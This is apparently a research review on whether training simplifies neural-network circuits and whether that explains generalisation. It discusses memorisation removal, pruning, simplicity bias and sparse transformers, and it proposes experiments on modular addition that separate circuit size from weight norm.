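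Supporters of the simplification hypothesis can reply that heuristics are still much simpler than a lookup table. There are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, but 28 patterns are enough to identify every sum, with ten for the last digit and 18 for the range (20 to 29, 30 to 39 and so on up to 190 to 199). The model still has to compute those patterns, but it can use each one for many sums. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) likewise expect learned programs to behave like collections of partial programs and heuristics, not like clean code. This reply reasonably defends the idea that networks learn compact computations, but to support the claim that training simplifies them, researchers would also need to show that the heuristics become fewer or simpler as training continues.

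### Removing what a model has memorised

In modular addition, weight decay removed the memorised answers and test accuracy jumped. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues removed much of the memorised material from larger models by editing their weights after training (*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, 2025).

Their method relies on how the curvature of the loss differs between directions in the weights. Suppose a model memorises 1,000 examples and uses a separate direction for each. Along each of these directions, the loss has a curvature of 100 for one example and is flat for the other 999, so the average curvature is 0.1. If all 1,000 examples also use a shared direction, with a curvature of 1 for each, the average curvature along it is 1. Removing the directions with low average curvature should therefore remove memorisation and leave shared computation in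 place.

Calculating every curvature exactly is impossible for a large model, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC. It splits a weight matrix into components that each connect one direction of the incoming signal to one direction of the output. The estimated curvature of a component is

λᵢ × μⱼ

where μⱼ is the average squared strength of the incoming signal in direction j, and λᵢ is the average squared strength of the gradient in output direction i. A component that few inputs use strongly, or that rarely affects the loss, gets a low value.

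In OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data, they edited three of the later layers and kept the components that made up 60% of the total curvature. Before the edit, the model could continue 99.9% of a set of memorised training passages word for word. Afterwards it could continue 3.4%. Other abilities suffered much less:

| Ability | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |
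| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Recalling facts from memory | 74–86% |
| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

The losses in mathematics were oddly specific. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues cannot say whether the model had memorised such sums or calculated them with machinery used for little else. Either explanation would fit the finding that arithmetic relies on many specialised heuristics. The edit also harmed recall of rare facts more than common ones. Accuracy in naming companies' chief executives dropped by 78%, while accuracy on the most common kinds of fact barely changed.

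The method had a stronger effect on an image model with 86 million weights. Merullo and colleagues trained the model with random labels on 10% of its images, which it could fit only by memorising them. Before the edit, it reproduced 81.6% of those random labels; afterwards, it reproduced 3.5%. It also gave the true label for 66.5% of the same images, up from 10.5%, although it had never been given those true labels in training. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. As in modular addition, the model already contained a general computation, and the memorised answers had been interfering with it.

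Unlike the image model, the language model got worse. Its perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, rose from 19.0 to 22.8. This is probably because the image model had memorised wrong labels, whereas much of what a language model stores is true and useful. Removing specialised computation seems to help when that computation gives wrong answers on new examples, but can do harm otherwise.

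*Deep Networks as Logical Circuits* (2020) made a similar repair on a smaller scale. It rewrote a classifier of handwritten digits as a logical circuit made of simpler classifiers, found a part that was memorising, and replaced it. This improved the classifier's performance on new images.

In both studies, the researchers removed the memorised material themselves, so the results do not show that training removes it. However, Merullo and colleagues also found that image models trained with stronger weight decay usually showed a sharper separation between the components used for memorised images and those used for ordinary ones. Weight decay may therefore help to separate the two kinds of computation, even in a network that still uses both.

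### What this means for flat minima

The curvature results also complicate the idea that flat minima generalise. In the case with 1,000 memorised examples, the average curvature is 0.1 in each of 1,000 directions, for a total of 100. A solution that uses only the shared direction has a total curvature of 1. The memorising solution is therefore a hundred times sharper in total, but its sharpest direction is ten times flatter.

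Large steps prevent gradient descent from settling where the curvature in the sharpest direction is too high. With full batches, that limit would not rule out memorisation in this example. With small batches it might, because each batch averages over fewer examples. In a batch of ten that includes one memorised example, the curvature along that example's direction is 10 instead of 0.1. Flatness could therefore still favour general solutions, but only if researchers use a measure that includes many slightly curved directions or is computed on a few examples at a time.

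### Does pruning help by making networks smaller?

Pruning removes weights from a network, often 80–90% of them, without harming test accuracy, and sometimes improves it. Smaller circuits may generalise better, but the extra training that pruned networks usually get could also explain the improvement. Modern methods remove some weights, train the network again, and repeat this many times.

Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization*, separated the effect of removing weights from the effect of the extra training that comes with it. They removed the smallest 20% of the remaining weights in each round, leaving about 1% after 20 rounds, and gave other networks the same retraining without removing any weights. On CIFAR10, the image network VGG-16 generalised equally well with and without pruning, as long as the pruned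 version kept more than 1% of its weights, so the extra training explained the improvement. On standard datasets, the unpruned networks matched or beat the best pruned ones for all five architectures tested.

The result was different when some training labels were random. With 15%, 30% and 60% random labels, pruning improved VGG-16's test accuracy by 5.2, 16.1 and 34.6 percentage points compared with ordinary training. Retraining without pruning did much worse than pruning. Removing weights made it harder for the network to memorise the random labels. In the unpruned network, the loss on these labels was 0.03 to 0.13 higher than on the true ones, but in the best pruned networks it was 1.38 to 2.97 higher. Narrower networks that had never been pruned also performed much better with random labels, which suggests that the improvement came from the smaller size itself.

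Reducing the number of weights helps a network ignore bad labels, but that does not explain why pruning helps on mostly clean data. This agrees with the results from small algorithmic networks, where removing a competing computation improved generalisation but shrinking a circuit that already worked made little difference.

Supporters of the simplification hypothesis can fairly object that Jin and colleagues counted weights, not the edges a circuit needs. An unpruned network may rely on only a few of its weights, and the extra training might have made its circuits smaller, but nobody measured them. However, this objection also means that pruning no longer counts as evidence for the hypothesis.

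### Robustness to deleted neurons

In *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* (Morcos and Barrett, 2018), DeepMind researchers deleted larger and larger groups of neurons from image classifiers. Networks that generalised well lost much less accuracy than networks that had memorised their training images. Easily interpreted neurons, such as those that responded only to cats, were no more important than neurons whose activity was hard to interpret.

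This seems at first to count against simpler circuits, because a network can keep working after losing a neuron if other neurons compute the same feature, and these duplicates add edges. For example, if one neuron with three edges computes a feature, deleting it destroys the feature. If ten such neurons compute it and the network averages their outputs, deleting one has little effect, but the circuit now has 30 edges.

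However, a small circuit can also make a network robust, because a random deletion is less likely to hit it. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons and ten are deleted at random. A circuit that needs 20 particular neurons survives only about 10% of the time, while one that needs three survives about 73% of the time. In a network that has memorised its training set, nearly every neuron may be used for at least one image, so almost any deletion would cause errors.

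Robustness therefore fits the hypothesis if it comes from small circuits, but not obviously if it comes from duplicates. With duplicates, whether it fits depends on how size is defined. If any one of the ten copies is enough to preserve the network's classifications, the smallest sufficient circuit has three edges, although the network uses 30. Morcos and Barrett's results do not distinguish these cases.

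### Functions that grow more complicated

The finding by Nakkiran and colleagues that networks first learn something close to a linear classifier is the main evidence that training makes functions more complicated, not simpler. They measured how much of a network's success a linear classifier could explain, using

μ = I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L)

Here F stands for the network's predictions, L for the linear classifier's predictions and Y for the true labels. I(F; Y) is the information that the network's predictions give about the labels, and I(F; Y | L) is the information they still give once the linear classifier's predictions are known. If the network always agrees with the linear classifier, I(F; Y | L) is zero and L accounts for all of I(F; Y).

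In one test, a network had to tell the first five CIFAR10 classes from the last five. By the time it was as accurate as a linear classifier, that classifier explained 80% of the network's performance. A random classifier with the same accuracy would have explained only 31%. The network then learned more complicated patterns but kept what it shared with the linear classifier, even when training continued until it fitted every example. Training used no weight decay or other explicit regularisation.

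Nakkiran and colleagues use this to explain generalisation. They suggest that a network first learns a simple function that works on new examples, and that later training adds to this function without destroying it. Their explanation doesn't require anything to become simpler. Language models also seem to learn simpler patterns first. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite studies in which small models first learned which word tends to follow another, then longer sequences, and later more complex structures such as nested parentheses.

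Nakkiran and colleagues themselves give some support to the earlier reply that a simple function can still have a complicated circuit. They point out that early in training the boundary between a network's classes may be very complex, even though its predictions mostly agree with a linear classifier's. The circuit behind these predictions could later become simpler while the network learns additional patterns. But this reply only shows that the two accounts are compatible. The early linear stage still explains some of the network's generalisation without any simplification, so the hypothesis would have to explain the rest.

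### The same picture from a messier computation

Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) that gradient descent can produce networks that compute correct outputs in needlessly messy ways. They compared small networks that draw the same picture, such as a skull. Users of the website Picbreeder had evolved some by repeatedly choosing pictures they found interesting. The researchers trained others by gradient descent to reproduce the finished pictures.

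In the evolved networks, changing a single weight could alter a meaningful part of the picture, such as opening the skull's mouth. In the trained networks, similar changes distorted the picture in ways that had little to do with its parts. The researchers call such representations fractured and entangled, because pieces of one concept are scattered across the network and mixed with unrelated ones. Gradient descent produced networks that output the right picture, but they did not compute it in the tidy way that the evolved networks did.

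These networks each had to draw only one picture and did not need to generalise to new ones, so there was little reason to expect reusable parts to develop. The result shows that gradient descent does not always simplify how networks compute, but the hypothesis only says that it does so when networks generalise. It is still a conjecture that large models have equally messy representations.

*What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) tests a related idea on a task that does require generalisation. It examines MaskGIT, an image generator, on simple objects that vary in properties such as size, colour and shape. In the standard version, removing the neurons associated with one property damaged all the properties about equally. When training included an added objective based on predicting continuous representations, the damage was mostly limited to that property.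 The study concludes that these more separate circuits help the model produce new combinations of properties.

This supports a link between tidy computation and generalisation, but it also shows that standard training did not produce the tidier version. Separate circuits are also not necessarily smaller, since computing two properties with shared neurons may take fewer neurons in total.

### When the simplest feature is the wrong one

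A bias towards simple features can also make networks generalise worse. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah and colleagues joined each picture of a car or truck to a handwritten digit that also indicated the correct class. The networks relied almost entirely on the digit, which is easier to recognise. When the digits were randomised, the networks' accuracy fell to about chance, although the vehicles were still clearly visible. In other experiments, networks relied on a simple feature when a more complicated one predicted the answer better, so they did worse even on new examples of the same kind as the training data.

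Kempf and colleagues found what may be a natural example in CLIP. Networks that had seen sketches of some classes were slightly less accurate on sketches of the remaining classes (28.1%) than networks that had seen no sketches (30.1%). They suspected that the networks had learned a shortcut: if a picture is a sketch, it must belong to one of the classes already seen as sketches. To test this, they replaced the training sketches with sketches of classes that were not possible answers in the test. Accuracy rose to 36.9%, as expected if the shortcut had been the problem.

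Singular learning theory gives a reason to expect such failures, since it predicts that learning from few data can favour a simple solution over a more accurate one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues suggest that, similarly, a network might learn the simpler solution first and switch to the better one later in training. They worry that AI systems could in this way learn a simplistic version of human values instead of the intended one.

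Supporters of the simplification hypothesis can reply that the failure in the first experiment comes from the data, because the digit was a perfect guide and nothing in the training data indicated that the vehicle was what mattered. This reply works when the data leave the right answer open. It does not work when networks use a simple feature over a more accurate but complicated one, because the complicated feature then fits the data better. Supporters therefore have to claim both that the task has a simple solution and that training would not favour an even simpler one that is wrong on new examples.

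### Models that see most text only once

In modular addition, the network trains on the same 3,830 sums thousands of times, so memorising the answers lowers its training loss quickly. Large language models train on most of their text only once, so their loss on a new passage is effectively a test loss. Memorising that passage helps later only if the same words come up again. These models may therefore never go through a stage of fitting their training data but failing on new text, and so may have no memorised solution to lose before they can generalise.

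Language models still memorise some text, as the OLMo-2 results show. Famous quotations and copied web pages can appear many times in the training data, even if the model goes through it only once. But the models also have general abilities, and memorisation need not come before them.

Sudden improvements also happen in these models. *Deep learning as program synthesis* describes the induction head, an attention circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts the word that followed it. Such circuits form abruptly, at the same time as a large improvement in the model's ability to learn from examples in its input. But these are new circuits, and the timing does not show that a more complicated circuit did the same job before.

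The hypothesis could be restated for these models without a memorising stage. Early in training, a model might compute an important feature with many narrow circuits that each work in a few contexts. Later, a few general circuits would replace them, much as in Pope's proposal that narrow circuits merge into broader ones.

Suppose a grammatical rule applies in 1,000 kinds of context, and the model has a separate circuit of 20 edges for each of 800 of them. Those circuits have 16,000 edges in total, and the model still fails in the other 200 contexts. A general circuit of 200 edges that covers all 1,000 contexts would correct those failures as soon as it became strong enough. Deleting the 800 narrow circuits afterwards would simplify the computation from 16,200 edges to 200 but change few answers, because the answers were already right.

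Even in this version, the model would improve on new text mainly by building the general circuit. Removing the narrow circuits would help only where they gave wrong answers. Researchers could look for this merging by checking whether the circuits for similar inputs become more alike during training. Gemma-2-2b has five families of addition circuits, which suggests that merging, if it happens, can be incomplete when training ends.

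## Experiments that would separate the explanations

In most experiments so far, circuit size and weight norm changed together, or the researchers measured only one of them. To separate the explanations, an experiment has to change one while holding the other fixed, and measure the effect on test accuracy.

### How the explanations could be related

The explanations may compete. If simplification makes networks generalise, a network with a small circuit should do well on new examples whatever its weight norm, margin or flatness. If one of those properties is responsible, it should improve generalisation even in a network whose circuits stay large.

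The two explanations may also be linked, with implicit regularisation helping the network generalise by making its circuits smaller. A preference for small norms would then help only when it removes edges, and the two-weight example shows that it does not always remove them.

Or both may follow from a common cause, such as the share of parameter space that each function fills. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) proves a result of this kind. In its setup, a narrow "teacher" network labels the training data, and a wider "student" network with random weights is kept only if it fits those labels. The student computes the same function as the teacher if a few of its hidden neurons have the teacher's weights and the rest have outgoing weights of zero. The incoming weights of the rest can then take any value, so many different students compute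 the teacher's function.

For example, suppose there are 40 inputs, the teacher has 6 hidden neurons, the student has 1,000, and each weight can take 16 values. Copying the teacher fixes 240 incoming weights and all 1,000 outgoing ones, out of 41,000. Buzaglo and colleagues' bound guarantees an error rate below 10%, with at least 95% probability, from about 34,500 training examples. A standard bound that counts all 41,000 weights would require about 1.1 million. These students need few neurons and generalise well, but training did not simplify anything. If this is the whole explanation, forcing a circuit to shrink should not improve generalisation.

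The table gives the predictions for five experiments, the first of which has two parts.

| Experiment | Simplification alone is responsible | Weight norm or a similar property alone is responsible | Chain | Common cause (volume) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink the circuit, hold the norm | Generalises sooner | No difference | Generalises sooner | No difference, unless the penalty changes the volumes |
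| Lower the norm, hold the circuit size | No difference | Generalises sooner | No difference | No difference |
| Compare gradient descent with random sampling | Accuracy depends on circuit size, whichever method found the network | Gradient descent does better even at equal circuit size | Gradient descent finds smaller circuits, which account for its advantage | Similar circuits and similar accuracy |
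| Make the least-norm and fewest-edge solutions disagree | Fewest-edge answers | Least-norm answers | Fewest-edge answers when the optimiser's preference favours few edges | Answers of the function that fills most space |
| Measure important and unimportant features separately | Important features simplify more | No link with importance | Important features simplify more, if the optimiser favours few edges | No link with importance |
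| Block simplification for a time | Generalisation is late | On time, if the norm can still fall | Generalisation is late | No firm prediction |

The chain and the simplification hypothesis on its own make similar predictions, because they differ only on what makes circuits small. To separate them, an experiment must change the optimiser's implicit bias and check whether circuit size changes as a result.

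### What existing interventions have tested

Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023), in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, tried to separate the effects of norm, sparsity and structure. They trained a network on addition modulo 67 until it generalised, removed its smallest weights, reset the others to their starting values and trained it again. This time test accuracy rose almost together with training accuracy. Unpruned networks with the same starting norm took much longer to generalise, as did equally sparse networks pruned before any training. They concluded that the faster generalisation depended on which weights remained. However, they chose those weights using a network that had already generalised, and they matched the norms only at the start.

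Another experiment started with a network that had memorised its training data and pruned it without changing the remaining weights. Its test accuracy reached 92% on average after 2,000 epochs. With ordinary weight decay instead of pruning, it was 95% after 1,000 epochs and 100% after 1,400. Removing connections can therefore turn a network that memorises into one that mostly generalises. But removing them also lowers the norm of the weights, so the experiment does not show whether the improvement came from having fewer connections or from the lower norm.

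In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) made circuits smaller from the start of training. They trained small language models on Python code and, after every step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually tightened the limit until about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks to a fixed standard. One task was to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark, which one model did with a circuit of 9 edges. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with a similar loss on the training text.

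Gao and colleagues were studying interpretability and did not test whether smaller circuits improve generalisation. They chose models with similar losses, so the comparison shows only that models with very different circuit sizes can predict similarly well. When they made a model sparser without adding weights, its predictions got worse. They also found a small circuit that fails on unusual inputs. It estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, so in a long list the average becomes too small and the model closes the list wrongly. Ordinary models of similar ability make the same mistake.

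In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) shrank circuits in fully trained language models. The method removes the edges with the least estimated effect, up to 30% at a time, then trains a small set of added weights so that the remaining circuit reproduces the original model's outputs. It keeps each cut only if accuracy on the task falls by no more than five percentage points and perplexity on other text rises by no more than 5%.

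In 30 of 32 cases across four tasks and eight models, the resulting circuits were smaller than those from the best search of the unchanged models, by a factor of 8.1 on average. Running the same procedure without changing any weights gave circuits 7.4 times larger than when the weights were changed, so most of the reduction came from changing the model rather than from a better search.

Ninety-one of the 96 condensed circuits stayed within the accuracy limit on new examples of the same kind. Senthil Kumar did not test whether the same circuits would appear with other kinds of input. Performance on harder versions of one task got worse in three of the four model families, and perplexity on a separate collection of text rose by a median of 9%. Shrinking these circuits therefore did not improve generalisation. This is weak evidence against the simplification hypothesis, because the method trains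 the smaller circuit to imitate the original model, which leaves it little room to do better.

### Changing circuit size and weight norm separately

The proposed experiment trains a network on addition modulo 113. The network has three weight matrices (embedding, hidden layer and output), ReLU units and no biases. It is trained on 40% of the pairs (5,108) and tested on the other 7,661. Notsawo and colleagues also trained on 40% of the pairs when a similar network grokked addition modulo 97.

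To control the norm, rescale each weight matrix to a fixed norm after every training step. To control circuit size, use a smooth version of the edge count,

S = Σ eᵢ / (eᵢ + τ)

where eᵢ is the estimated change in the network's outputs on the training pairs when edge i carries its average signal, and τ is the tolerance. An edge with an effect of 9τ counts as 0.9 and one with an effect of τ/9 counts as 0.1. Adding λ(S − S*)² to the loss pushes the count towards a target S*, with λ setting the strength of the push. The experiment has six groups:

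| Group | Norm of each matrix | Circuit size |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | N | Free |
| Small circuit | N | A quarter of the baseline's |
| Random removal | N | As in the small-circuit group, but with edges removed at random |
| Small norm, circuit held | N/2 | Same as the baseline's |
| Small norm, circuit free | N/2 | Free |
| Small norm, outputs restored | N/2, with outputs multiplied by 8 | Same as the baseline's |

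The last group is needed because halving all three matrices divides the logits by eight, which changes the loss and the speed of training. If a smaller norm helps only when the logits also shrink, the benefit comes from the smaller logits.

**Seeds.** Five pilot seeds are used to choose N and λ. N should be large enough that the baseline generalises late, between epochs 10,000 and 20,000, but small enough that a network with norm N/2 can still fit the training data. These settings stay fixed for 24 new seeds. Each seed determines the starting weights and training pairs for all six groups, so there are 144 runs of 60,000 epochs.

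**Measurements.** Experimenters would record accuracy, norms and average logit size every 500 epochs. Every 2,500 epochs, they would measure the circuit with a method not used in training, such as masks trained on every edge from three random starts. The circuit size is the smallest number of edges that reproduces 99% of the network's answers on the training pairs. A network's generalisation time is the first epoch at which test accuracy reaches 95% and stays at or above that level for the next four measurements. If this never happens, the network's time is set to 60,000 epochs.

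**Decision rule.** One group counts as generalising earlier than another if it takes at least 20% less time to generalise in at least 18 of the 24 seeds. If each group were equally likely to be faster, it would meet this criterion at most 1.1% of the time. The groups count as not materially different if the 95% confidence interval for the median ratio of their times lies between 0.8 and 1.25. Any other result is inconclusive.

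The controls must also have worked. At the last circuit measurement before either network in a pair generalises, the small-circuit network must have at most half as many edges as the baseline. Where the circuit is held, its size must be within 10% of the baseline's. A comparison does not count if more than six seeds fail its check.

| Small circuit | Small norm, circuit held | Small norm, circuit free | Explanation favoured |
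|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | No difference | No difference | Simplification alone |
| Earlier | No difference | Earlier | Chain |
| No difference | Earlier | Earlier | Weight norm alone |
| No difference | No difference | No difference | Common cause |

All comparisons in this table are with the baseline. The small-circuit group must also generalise earlier than the random-removal group, because otherwise the improvement may come from having fewer weights. If the small-circuit group and the small-norm group with the circuit held fixed both generalise earlier than the baseline, circuit size and norm each have a separate effect.

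If the small-circuit group is no faster than the baseline, that counts against both the simplification hypothesis and the chain. If lowering the norm makes no difference while the circuit is held fixed, norm is not a direct cause on this task. A faster small-circuit group would also count against the common-cause explanation, but supporters of the volume account could reply that the penalty changes how much space each function fills. Random sampling could test this reply on addition modulo 5, since a random function fits ten training pairs about once in 9.8 million tries.

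### Comparing gradient descent with random sampling

One experiment would train a set of networks on a small image task by gradient descent, and find another set by guess and check, sampling weights at random until a network fits the training data. It would then run the same circuit search on both sets. If the randomly sampled networks generalise as well as the trained ones and have circuits as small, simplification during training is not necessary for generalisation.

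The networks need the same training loss, not only the same training accuracy. Peleg and Hein kept networks of both kinds only if they made no training errors, but the losses of such networks can still differ. Alexander and colleagues define guess and check with a threshold on the training loss. A stricter version would accept only networks whose losses fall within a narrow band. It should also fix the norm of each layer, because rescaling a layer changes the loss.

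Guess and check works only with very few examples, but Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, used a method from physics to study training sets of up to 600 images in ten classes. It estimates g(A, Q), the number of networks that get A training images and Q test images right. Their networks had between about 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each either −1 or 1. The method starts from one network and repeatedly proposes flipping a few weights. It accepts a move to a network with scores A′ and Q′ with probability

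min(1, g(A, Q) / g(A′, Q′))

The method always accepts a move to a combination of scores that is a million times rarer than the present one, but accepts the reverse move only once in a million tries. It therefore visits rare combinations about as often as common ones. Because the true g is unknown at the start, the method raises its estimate of g for a combination after each visit, until it visits all combinations about equally often.

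Pakman and colleagues found that the advantage of gradient descent over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. They suggest this is why Peleg and Hein, who used at most 32 examples, saw a large advantage, while Yang and colleagues, who used more data, found support for the volume account. Pakman and colleagues did not examine circuits, but researchers could save some of the sampled networks that fit every training image and run a circuit search on them.

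If every weight is −1 or 1, all networks of the same shape have the same norm, so norm cannot explain any difference in accuracy between them. The drawback is that no weight can be zero, so circuits can shrink only if some signals cancel or don't matter. Allowing zeros would fix this, but the squared norm would then equal the number of non-zero weights, so the experiment could no longer separate the two explanations.

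The experiment should also control for architecture, because Teney and Hartmann found that the simplicity of random networks depends on components such as ReLU units. Repeating the comparison with another activation function would show whether the sampled networks have small circuits only in some architectures.

The simplification hypothesis would lose support if the sampled networks had much larger circuits but generalised equally well. The chain would lose support if gradient descent did not find smaller circuits, or if it still generalised better than sampled networks with circuits of the same size. Explanations based on the optimiser would be much weaker if gradient descent generalised no better than sampling overall. A large advantage for gradient descent that persisted as the training set grew would count against the volume account.

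### Making small norm and few edges give different answers

The third experiment trains a network to add 25 random inputs. In training, a 26th input always equals one-tenth of the sum, so the network can get the right answer by adding the 25 inputs or by multiplying the 26th by 10. On new examples, the 26th input no longer equals one-tenth of the sum. For example, it might be 0.5 when the other inputs add up to 3, so multiplying it by 10 would give 5.

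In a network without hidden layers, using only the 26th input takes one edge with a weight of 10. Adding up the other inputs takes 25 edges with a weight of 1 each, but has a Euclidean norm of only 5. The least-norm solution mixes the two methods, giving a weight of 0.8 to each of the 25 inputs and 2 to the last one. Its answer to the new example is 0.8 × 3 + 2 × 0.5 = 3.4. Changing the scale of the 26th input changes the least-norm solution but not the fewest-edge solution:

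| 26th input, as a share of the sum | Least Euclidean norm | Least sum of absolute values | Fewest edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 3.4 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 3.0 | 3 | 5 |

The entries are the answers to the same new example, assuming enough varied training data to rule out other solutions.

For this simple network, theory already gives the result, since gradient descent from zero finds the solution with the least Euclidean norm. How networks with hidden layers behave is still an open question. A network with one layer of ReLU units can get the answer from the 26th input using four edges, two for positive values and two for negative ones, while adding up the other 25 inputs takes 52 edges. Training some copies of such a network with a weak penalty on the norm would show which solution a small norm favours. The volume account could be tested by random sampling on a version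 with only three or four inputs.

The same training data can be paired with two different tests. The correct answer is the sum of the first 25 inputs in one test and whatever the 26th input indicates in the other. A network that does well on one test will do badly on the other, even though its weights and circuits are the same in both.

If networks still gave outputs close to 5 when the scale was 0.01, neither kind of norm would describe which solutions training tends to find. If the outputs were close to 3, training would not be finding the smallest circuit, which would count against the simplification hypothesis as an account of training. An experiment could test the chain by changing the optimiser's bias while keeping the data fixed. One way is to vary depth, since Notsawo and colleagues found that deeper linear networks can recover sparse solutions without a penalty. If the chain is right,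 the outputs will move towards 5 only in networks whose circuits also lose edges. The volume account would fail if the trained networks regularly gave a different output from most random networks that fit the data.

### Comparing important and unimportant features

The prediction most specific to the simplification hypothesis is that important features simplify more than unimportant ones. A preference for small norms or flat minima gives no particular reason to expect this.

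A suitable task would combine 20 small problems in one network. Each problem would be to compute the parity of a different set of three bits, and part of the input would indicate which problem to solve. Ten would each make up 9% of the training examples, and the other ten would each make up 1%. Removing the circuit for a common problem would therefore raise the average loss nine times as much as removing the circuit for a rare one. A second run would start from the same weights but swap the common and rare problems, in case some are easier than others.

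For each problem, simplification is

s = log₂(largest circuit size during training / final circuit size)

A circuit that shrinks from 80 edges to 20 has s = 2, and one that shrinks from 80 to 40 has s = 1. The comparison should include only problems that the network learns to solve on the training data, since a feature it never learns has no circuit to simplify.

Common problems also receive more training. An experiment could give every problem the same number of different training examples and repeat the examples of common problems more often. This would control for the variety of the data but not for the number of updates. Comparing circuits when each problem first reaches the same training loss would help. No control can remove the confound completely, because a feature that affects the loss more also produces larger gradients.

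The hypothesis predicts a larger s for common problems, and that test accuracy on each problem will rise when its own circuit shrinks. Weight decay could instead remove more edges from the circuits for rare problems, because the loss does less to preserve them. The volume account predicts no difference due to importance, since all 20 problems have the same form. It would count against the hypothesis if the circuits for rare problems simplified as much as those for common ones, or if the network generalised on common problems without simplifying their circuits. A consistent difference in favour of common problems would count against both the norm and volume explanations, unless it disappeared when the problems had the same training loss. The chain would be wrong if changing the optimiser's preference changed test accuracy but not circuit size.

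A further test would shrink the circuits for common and rare problems by equal amounts and compare the effects. *Circuit Condensation* shows that circuits can be shrunk selectively. When Senthil Kumar condensed the circuit for working out which of two people receives something in a sentence, it shrank by a median factor of 16, while the circuits for three other tasks stayed the same size. The smaller circuits in this experiment should learn from the training labels instead of copying the original network's answers, so that they have a chance to improve.

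### Blocking simplification at chosen times

If simplification causes generalisation, temporarily preventing simplification should delay generalisation. One way to prevent it is to add λ × max(0, S₀ − S)² to the loss, where S is the smooth edge count and S₀ is its value when the penalty is introduced. This penalises the network for losing edges but not for gaining them.

Blocks could begin at the end of each phase in Nanda and colleagues' main run (epochs 1,400, 9,400 and 14,000) and last for 2,000, 4,000 or 8,000 epochs. If simplification is necessary, a longer block before or during cleanup should delay generalisation for longer, and test accuracy should rise once the block ends. A block that begins at epoch 14,000 should make no difference, because the network has already generalised.

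The block should have two versions. One stops the whole network from losing edges, including those that store memorised answers. This would probably delay generalisation because those answers interfere with the general circuit. The other preserves only the edges of the rotation circuit and lets the network lose the rest. A delay in this version would be much stronger evidence that the general circuit itself has to become simpler. *MINAR* gives a reason to doubt that this delay would occur, since its network generalised before most of the pruning.

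A control group should have an equally strong block on the same number of randomly chosen edges, because any extra penalty may slow training. The block must also leave the norm free to fall. Networks might satisfy the penalty by keeping useless edges that cancel one another out, so a separate circuit search is needed to confirm that the block worked.

If neither version of the block delayed generalisation more than the control did, both the simplification hypothesis and the chain would lose support. If generalisation were delayed even though the norm fell on schedule, that would count against the norm as the direct cause. The volume account does not predict when a network will generalise. Evidence would count against it if blocked networks settled permanently on a different function, even though random sampling under the same restriction usually found the original one.

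### Problems with interpreting the results

Penalties usually change more than one property of a network. An L1 penalty changes both the number of edges and the norm, and the compression regulariser of DeMoss and colleagues combines three penalties. Fixing the norm of each matrix only partly solves this problem, because rescaling can still move weight between the two sides of a hidden neuron without changing the network's outputs. Experiments should therefore balance each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights before comparing norms. Using two different penalties on circuit size would also help, since they are unlikely to have the same side effects.

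Errors in finding circuits could be as large as the effect under study. Senthil Kumar checked every possible subset of edges in 19 small circuits. Eleven were as small as possible, but one had 12 edges when three would have been enough. In a coarser version of the study, running the same procedure again gave a circuit of 67 edges instead of 18. The ablation method also matters. Some circuits worked when the removed edges carried signals from a mismatched prompt but had zero accuracy when those edges carried average signals. Before any comparison, researchers should build circuits of known size into test networks and check how closely the search recovers them. If the search is often wrong by a factor of two, a measured halving of circuit size is weak evidence that the circuit shrank.

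If researchers select features because they have tidy circuits at the end of training, those features will probably appear to have become simpler along the way, whether or not the hypothesis is true. Artificial tasks avoid this bias because the problem determines the features. For language models, researchers could identify features in one set of training runs and measure them in another.

Sparse models may make this easier. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of their individual non-zero weights have an understandable role, unlike those in ordinary models. But the training procedure forces these models to be sparse, so they cannot show whether ordinary training would simplify the same features.
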